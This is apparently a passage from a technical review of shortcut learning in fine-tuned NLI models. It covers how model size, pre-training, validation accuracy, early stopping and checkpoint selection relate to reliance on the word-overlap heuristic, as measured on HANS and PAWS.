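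Increasing a model's size can also improve other skills before it reduces reliance on shortcuts. In Bhargava and colleagues' experiments, BERT-medium's accuracy on MNLI was 15 points higher than BERT-tiny's, but all the small BERTs stayed near chance on HANS.

Results for question answering are mixed. *Think Twice* (2023) found that models with more parameters and more pre-training data generally relied less on shortcuts, although RoBERTa-large and ELECTRA-base were exceptions for a cue based on answer length. The paper also speculates that more pre-training data might make some shortcuts more attractive, because a model that is good at recognizing names can use them to guess an answer, and gives BERT-base and RoBERTa-base as an example. Better features can therefore help with the shortcut as well as the task, which fits Lovering and colleagues' emphasis on *relative* extractability.

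Much larger models also rely on dataset shortcuts. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested eight large language models and several fine-tuned encoders on inference examples with the nouns removed. Regardless of size, the systems that answered directly kept 36 to 72 percent of their above-chance performance on MNLI. Chance is 33 percent, so a model that normally scores 90 percent would score about 62 percent if it kept half. On ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool existing models, the same systems kept only 14 to 29 percent. The only model that did not follow this pattern was one that reasoned before answering.

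Familiarity with MNLI does not explain the difference, because all eight language models also kept more of their performance on new items written in MNLI's style than on new items without its cues. However, a model that uses a cue when the nouns are missing may not rely on it when the whole sentence is available. The result shows that larger models still detect such cues, but it is weaker evidence about how much they depend on them.

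### Encoder families that share their training data

Most comparisons between sizes use models from 2018 to 2020, whose developers changed several things along with size. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) released the Ettin encoders, which are much better suited to this comparison. They come in six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, all pre-trained on the same public data, up to 2 trillion tokens. Each has a matching text generator with the same architecture and training data.

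On ordinary MNLI examples, accuracy rises steadily with size, from 79.5 percent for the smallest encoder to 91.8 percent for the largest. Pre-training also matters a great deal. The 68-million-parameter Ettin encoder scores 87.0 percent, slightly above the 86.3 percent scored by BERT-large, which is five times its size.

The pre-training objective also has a large effect when the data are the same. The 150-million-parameter encoder reached 89.2 percent on MNLI, while the 400-million-parameter generator reached 88.2. Training generators as encoders for another 50 billion tokens did not close the gap. Differences between BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA could therefore reflect their objectives as much as their data.

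*ModernELECTRA* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its 31-million-parameter encoder, which learned partly by detecting replaced words, as ELECTRA does, averaged 86.0 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI and QQP. The Ettin encoder of about the same size averaged 83.5. One of the largest gains, 7.5 points, was in judging whether sentences are grammatical, a skill that should help with word order. But a better score on an ordinary test does not establish that a model uses shortcuts less.

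Weller and colleagues evaluated their encoders mainly on standard classification and retrieval tasks, not on HANS or PAWS. Their one study of bias tested pronoun associations learned in pre-training, without fine-tuning. Larger models chose female pronouns more often, but the trend was irregular for encoders, and all the models still favored male pronouns.

The Ettin models would still allow a direct test of the three explanations. Researchers could fine-tune all six sizes on MNLI with many seeds and record accuracy on both halves of HANS. Since the pre-training data are the same, any advantage of the larger encoders would have to come from size. Repeating the experiment with adapters would show how much of that advantage remains when fine-tuning can change only a few weights.

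Weller and colleagues also saved 236 checkpoints of each model during pre-training, one every 8.5 billion tokens. Fine-tuning a series of these would show the effect of more pre-training at a fixed size. Only the first few checkpoints fall in the range where Warstadt and colleagues saw a preference for grammar emerge. Most also date from before the pre-training learning rate began to fall, so to compare finished models, researchers would need to continue pre-training from each checkpoint while lowering the rate to zero, and then fine-tune.

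## How rising in-domain accuracy can hide shortcut use

Developers usually decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep by measuring in-domain accuracy on a validation set. This accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model relies on word overlap, because the MNLI and QQP validation sets contain very few pairs on which the overlap heuristic is wrong.

### How few counterexamples a validation set holds

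By Tu and colleagues' count, 727 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs are counterexamples with complete word overlap. If the 9,815 validation pairs have the same proportion, about 18 of them are counterexamples:

9,815 × 727 / 392,702 ≈ 18

A model that went from getting all 18 counterexamples wrong to getting them all right would gain less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. QQP has 247 counterexamples among its 363,846 training pairs, so its validation set of 40,430 pairs should have about 27, and the same improvement there would add about 0.07 points. A larger validation set would not make these gains bigger, because the most a model can gain is the counterexamples' share of the data.

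The 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues differed by up to 1.2 points on MNLI, more than six times the largest possible gain from the 18 counterexamples in the validation set. Even a large improvement on those counterexamples would therefore be hard to see in overall accuracy. If a model improved on them by 67 points, as RoBERTa-base did on the inconsistent overlap pairs in HANS, it would get only 12 more of them right and gain 0.12 points on MNLI.

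This limit applies only to pairs with complete overlap. Pairs with partial overlap are far more common, and a model that stops relying on overlap may improve on those too. Tu and colleagues removed up to 6.4 percent of the training data when they took out high-overlap counterexamples. A validation set with the same share would have about 630 such pairs, and getting another tenth of them right would add 0.6 points to accuracy. This may partly explain why BERT-large gained about a point on MNLI while its heuristic gap shrank. But many other improvements could also add a point, so the gain alone does not show that the model changed its strategy.

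### Accuracy that rises and accuracy that stays flat

In-domain accuracy can be misleading because it can rise while a model is adopting a shortcut and stay flat while the model is giving one up.

In Tu and colleagues' 20-epoch runs, accuracy on ordinary examples leveled off around the third epoch, while accuracy on HANS and PAWS-QQP rose until about the tenth. They also saw BERT's validation loss increase while its validation accuracy stayed almost the same. They suggest that the model was becoming less confident in answers that were still correct. A developer who stopped training when ordinary accuracy leveled off, or who kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, would miss much of the later improvement.

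Accuracy should rise as a model adopts a shortcut that is right more often than guessing. If the validation set has the same proportions that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted in the training set, about 54 of its pairs should support the overlap heuristic and 7 should contradict it. A model that guesses among three labels gets about 20 of these 61 right. A model that labels them all "entailment" gets 54 right, which adds about 0.35 points to its overall accuracy. Adopting the shortcut therefore looks like ordinary learning, because accuracy is rising by tens of points for many other reasons at the same time.

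Du and colleagues' experiment with a planted quotation mark shows that a finished model can rely heavily on a shortcut and still have nearly normal MNLI accuracy. It does not show how the reliance and the accuracy developed during training.

Researchers need checkpoints from within the first epoch to see how a model adopts the overlap heuristic. In Bandel and colleagues' experiments, BERT-base's heuristic gap was already 94 points by the end of that epoch, so a curve with one point per epoch begins after the model has adopted the shortcut. Their extra test of ELECTRA-large in the middle of the first epoch adds only one earlier point. Tests every few hundred steps would show the rise if they covered several seeds. An untrained classifier may give almost every pair the same label, so a single run could start with a large gap by chance.

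These tests would also need separate scores for the entailment and non-entailment examples in HANS, since overall accuracy can stay at 50 percent while a model moves from guessing to always answering "entailment."

### Smooth curves on MNLI, unstable curves on HANS

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed comparison of in-domain and diagnostic accuracy during training, in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*. They trained eight models on MNLI and SNLI combined, with ten seeds each, and saved a checkpoint of the transformer models every 500 steps, which gave 117 checkpoints per run over about two epochs.

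BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI followed a smooth curve that was nearly the same in every run, while its accuracy on HANS fluctuated. At the end of training, the standard deviation across the ten runs was 0.24 points on MNLI and 1.51 on HANS. It was 3.76 on a test of reasoning about numbers, where accuracy could change sharply from one checkpoint to the next.

The standard deviation of 1.51 points is much smaller than the 12 points that McCoy and colleagues found, partly because the 1.51 figure covers all of HANS. Juneja and colleagues found that runs with higher accuracy on the inconsistent half of a HANS heuristic tend to have lower accuracy on the consistent half, so the differences partly cancel in the overall score.

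Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the checkpoints that do best on one test set also do best on another. Within each run, they calculated the rank correlation between the checkpoints' accuracies on two test sets, then averaged it over the seeds. The correlations among the standard sets (SNLI and the two MNLI validation sets) were above 0.95. Correlations between these sets and the diagnostic sets were low, especially for the number test and a word-overlap test made by altering MNLI examples.

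The high correlations among the standard sets suggest that small changes in MNLI accuracy reflect real learning, not just noise. Most of that learning does not carry over to the diagnostic sets. However, noise in the diagnostic scores must also lower their correlations with the standard sets, so a low correlation does not prove that the underlying trends are unrelated.

To find the source of the instability, Zhou and colleagues split the variance of a model's accuracy across seeds into two parts. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. For a test with N examples:

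Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) × Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) × Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first part is the variance that would remain if every example changed independently. The second part is a sum over all pairs of different examples, and it is large when many examples switch between right and wrong together. The table gives the square root of each part for BERT-base, in percentage points.

| Test set | Total | Single examples | Covariance between examples |
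|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Word overlap test | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| Number test | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

Single examples account for more than half of the variance between runs on MNLI but less than 1 percent on HANS. The 30,000 HANS examples vary between runs about as much as 130 independent examples would. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to HANS being built from templates, because examples from the same template tend to change together.

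This grouping makes HANS sensitive to a change in strategy, which is its purpose, but it also makes a single checkpoint's score unreliable.

### Whether accuracy on different tests rises together

Other research suggests that in-domain accuracy is a good guide to performance elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. When both accuracies were rescaled with the z function from signal detection theory, the results often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For classifiers trained on the image collection CIFAR-10 and tested on a newer version of it, the line accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation. Training a network for longer moved it along the same line.

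A similar pattern appears across different encoders. The next table gives Zhou and colleagues' averages over ten runs. ESIM is a network that predates BERT, and XLNet is a pre-trained transformer from 2019.

| Model | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 77.4% | 49.9% |
| ESIM with pre-trained word vectors | 79.8% | 50.1% |
| BERT-base | 84.7% | 62.3% |
| BERT-large | 86.6% | 72.4% |
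| XLNet-base | 86.8% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.6% | 72.5% |
| XLNet-large | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0% | 75.9% |

Only BERT-large and XLNet-base are out of order, so the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.98. Choosing the model with the highest MNLI accuracy among these eight would also have selected the best one on HANS. Within a single run, however, MNLI accuracy poorly predicted which checkpoint did best on the diagnostic sets. Better pre-training and larger model size improve both scores, which creates the strong correlation between models, but pre-training and size stay fixed during fine-tuning.

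Even across models, the relationship between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy depends on the task. *GLUE-X* (2022) found it roughly linear overall for text models, but extremely weak for QQP and another paraphrase dataset.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, and two of their explanations apply to diagnostic sets. One is that test examples may be too similar to each other. On images of tissue from a new hospital, models with 95 percent in-domain accuracy scored anywhere from 50 to 95 percent. They suspected that similarity between images from the same hospital contributed to this spread. To test this, they replaced the varied test images in CIFAR-10 with many altered copies of a few, and accuracy on unfamiliar data became much more variable. HANS has the same weakness because its examples come from 30 templates.

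The other explanation comes from a simple mathematical model, in which they proved that the two accuracies follow a nearly straight line if the new data differ from the old in a random direction, unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. The line can break down if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. HANS and PAWS come close to this case, because each was built around a rule that models were suspected of using. The straight line is therefore least likely to hold on a diagnostic set.

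Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies also missed exceptions because of how they sampled models. Using the same tissue images, they retrained the last layer of ten pre-trained networks, each with ten seeds, for one to ten epochs. For nearly every network, accuracy on the new hospital fell as in-domain accuracy rose over the epochs. The pattern disappeared when they pooled all the networks and kept only the ten-epoch models, which is how many studies compare models. They found similar trade-offs in four of five other datasets and concluded that in-domain validation is poorly suited to early stopping.

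Validation accuracy was a poor guide to the best checkpoint in both their results and Tu and colleagues', but the two have opposite implications for training time. On the tissue images, the best checkpoint tended to come before in-domain accuracy peaked, so stopping earlier would have helped. On MNLI, stopping when in-domain accuracy leveled off would have hurt, because the best checkpoint for HANS came later. Validation accuracy alone therefore doesn't give a fixed rule for whether to train for more or less time.

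One diagnostic set may not be a reliable substitute for another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the text generators OPT and OLMo2 on up to 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI and tracked their accuracy on seven other test sets, including HANS and PAWS. For each test set, they fitted a curve that predicted a checkpoint's score from its in-domain accuracy. They then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across test sets, to see whether checkpoints that did better than predicted on one set also did so on another. Some pairs of test sets had a positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, with no consistent trend by model size or training set.

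The checkpoints with the highest in-domain accuracy also varied widely. A 30-billion-parameter OPT model trained on MNLI averaged 89.0 percent on MNLI, 59.3 percent on HANS and 48.6 percent on PAWS. Chance was 50 percent on all three. These models learned from very few examples and are not encoders, so their curves may differ from BERT's. But the study gives little reason to assume that a checkpoint chosen for its HANS score will also do well on PAWS.

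### What in-domain accuracy reveals about a run's basin

In-domain accuracy gives some information about which runs rely most on word overlap. The two groups of BERT runs that Juneja and colleagues identified differed by only 0.5 points on MNLI, compared with 20.5 points on the inconsistent overlap pairs. But MNLI scores vary so little within each group that 0.5 points is 2.5 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a random run from the overlap basin would beat a random run from the larger basin on MNLI only about 4 percent of the time. Choosing the best of several seeds by MNLI accuracy should therefore usually avoid the overlap basin.

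MNLI accuracy has limited value for detecting shortcut use. A developer with only one run cannot tell whether 83.9 percent is low for that setup, and many runs in the larger basin also do badly on the overlap pairs. Across the 100 runs, models with higher MNLI accuracy tended to do better on the inconsistent overlap pairs but worse on the inconsistent constituent pairs, so selecting for MNLI accuracy may favor one shortcut over another. However, Juneja and colleagues suggest that a run that avoids the constituent heuristic may simply have learned less syntax.

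Juneja and colleagues caution that the link between basin and in-domain accuracy may also be weaker than it looks, because they used the same validation data to form the groups and to measure accuracy.

### Early stopping and checkpoint choice

Early stopping commonly ends training when validation accuracy has not improved for a set number of epochs. In experiments by Tu and colleagues, stopping after two epochs without improvement would have ended BERT-base's training around the fifth epoch, about halfway to its peak on HANS. They concluded that in-domain accuracy is not enough for deciding when to stop training or which model to select, and that robustness needs new criteria.

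Zhou and colleagues tested how much a better criterion for choosing checkpoints could help. They chose a checkpoint by its accuracy on 80 percent of each diagnostic set and tested it on the other 20 percent. Compared with choosing by MNLI accuracy, this raised BERT-base's accuracy from 61.6 to 64.3 percent on HANS and from 59.9 to 66.0 percent on the word overlap test. The scores did not become reliably more stable, and on the word overlap test the standard deviation across runs tripled from 0.9 to 2.7 points.

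The gain on HANS is small even though both parts of the split share the same templates, which should favor a larger gain. One reason may be that the runs lasted only about two epochs. Better checkpoint selection cannot recover an improvement that would have come in the tenth epoch. For the overlap heuristic, training long enough may therefore matter more than checkpoint selection.

Research on shortcuts often selects models by worst-group accuracy instead. Researchers divide the validation examples into groups, usually by label and by whether the shortcut cue is present, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst group. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing robustness, still uses this rule for BERT. It saves ten checkpoints per run and stops training if worst-group accuracy doesn't improve for three checkpoints in a row. Its MNLI runs last 3,000 steps,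 which is about a quarter of an epoch if batches hold 32 examples, so this setup could not detect the slow improvement that Tu and colleagues saw.

Worst-group accuracy is also noisy when the worst group is small. If that group is the 18 or so non-entailment validation pairs with complete overlap, each pair changes the accuracy by 5.6 points. A model that gets about half of them right has a standard error of 12 points, so differences between neighboring checkpoints would be mostly noise. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports a similar problem with images. Its validation set had so few minority examples that selecting by average accuracy over the groups chose a model that did worse on test data than another candidate.

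Moving counterexamples from the training set to the validation set would make the estimate more precise. With 200 of them, the standard error would fall to about 3.5 points. But this would remove from training the examples that seem to help a model unlearn the shortcut. A looser definition of overlap, such as the 80 percent threshold that Tu and colleagues used for their training curves, provides more validation examples without taking any from training. A developer can calculate accuracy on the high-overlap non-entailments in MNLI's validation set without new data or labels, but has to suspect word overlap in advance.

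### Choosing a model without labeled counterexamples

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to avoid group labels, which require someone to identify the shortcut and mark the examples it affects. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) point out in *ShortcutProbe* that methods that infer groups during training often still need group labels in the validation set to specify which biases to address.

The simplest substitute is worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the model's worst label. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses it when group labels are missing. It can reveal a shortcut that causes many errors on one label, but it would barely change if a model relied on word overlap on MNLI. Each label has about 3,270 validation examples, so even if all 18 counterexamples had the same label, they would change that label's accuracy by only about half a percentage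 point.

Average validation accuracy can be enough for selecting models if the validation set includes plenty of counterexamples. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tested its training method on Waterbirds, a set of bird photos in which the background is the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 90.9 percent with group labels and 89.3 percent without them, when it selected models by average validation accuracy. The paper notes that this works when the validation data are representative of the test data. MNLI's validation set is not representative of HANS, so the result is weak evidence that this would work for the word-overlap shortcut.

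Researchers can also try to estimate a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data without labels, for example from its confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods on images and found that they failed on datasets with strong shortcuts. The methods worked much better on subgroups of images without a strong link between cue and label, which suggests that the shortcuts caused the failure.

ShortcutProbe searches held-out data for features inside the model that lead it to give the same answer to examples with different correct labels, then retrains the last layer so that the model stops relying on those features. The shortcut does not have to be named in advance, but the held-out data must contain examples on which it fails. The validation sets of MNLI and QQP have very few such examples for the complete-overlap shortcut.

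Ravuru and Srivastava report the most relevant results for text encoders. They prompt a language model to propose surface patterns in 5,000 training examples, without showing it the labels, and to write each pattern as a short program that returns true or false. They keep the patterns that are statistically associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. After counterfactual edits confirm that the encoder relies on a pattern, they use the program to sort the training examples into groups by label and by whether the pattern is present. Finally, they retrain the encoder's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group.

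On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.1 percent, the same as with human-labeled groups. On MNLI, the groups helped raise accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points. These results come from retraining models, not from choosing checkpoints. The same programs could sort a validation set and produce a worst-group score after every epoch, but no one seems to have tested whether that score would identify the checkpoints that rely least on word overlap.

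Juneja and colleagues found that the loss barriers between BERT runs predict accuracy on the inconsistent overlap pairs, even when the loss is computed on the training set alone. In principle, a developer could use this to compare runs without any diagnostic examples, by training many models, grouping them by these barriers and discarding the runs in the wrong basin. The method takes a lot of compute, since comparing all pairs among 100 models took 114 GPU-hours. The barriers also don't show which basin is better, and the rarer one is not always worse.
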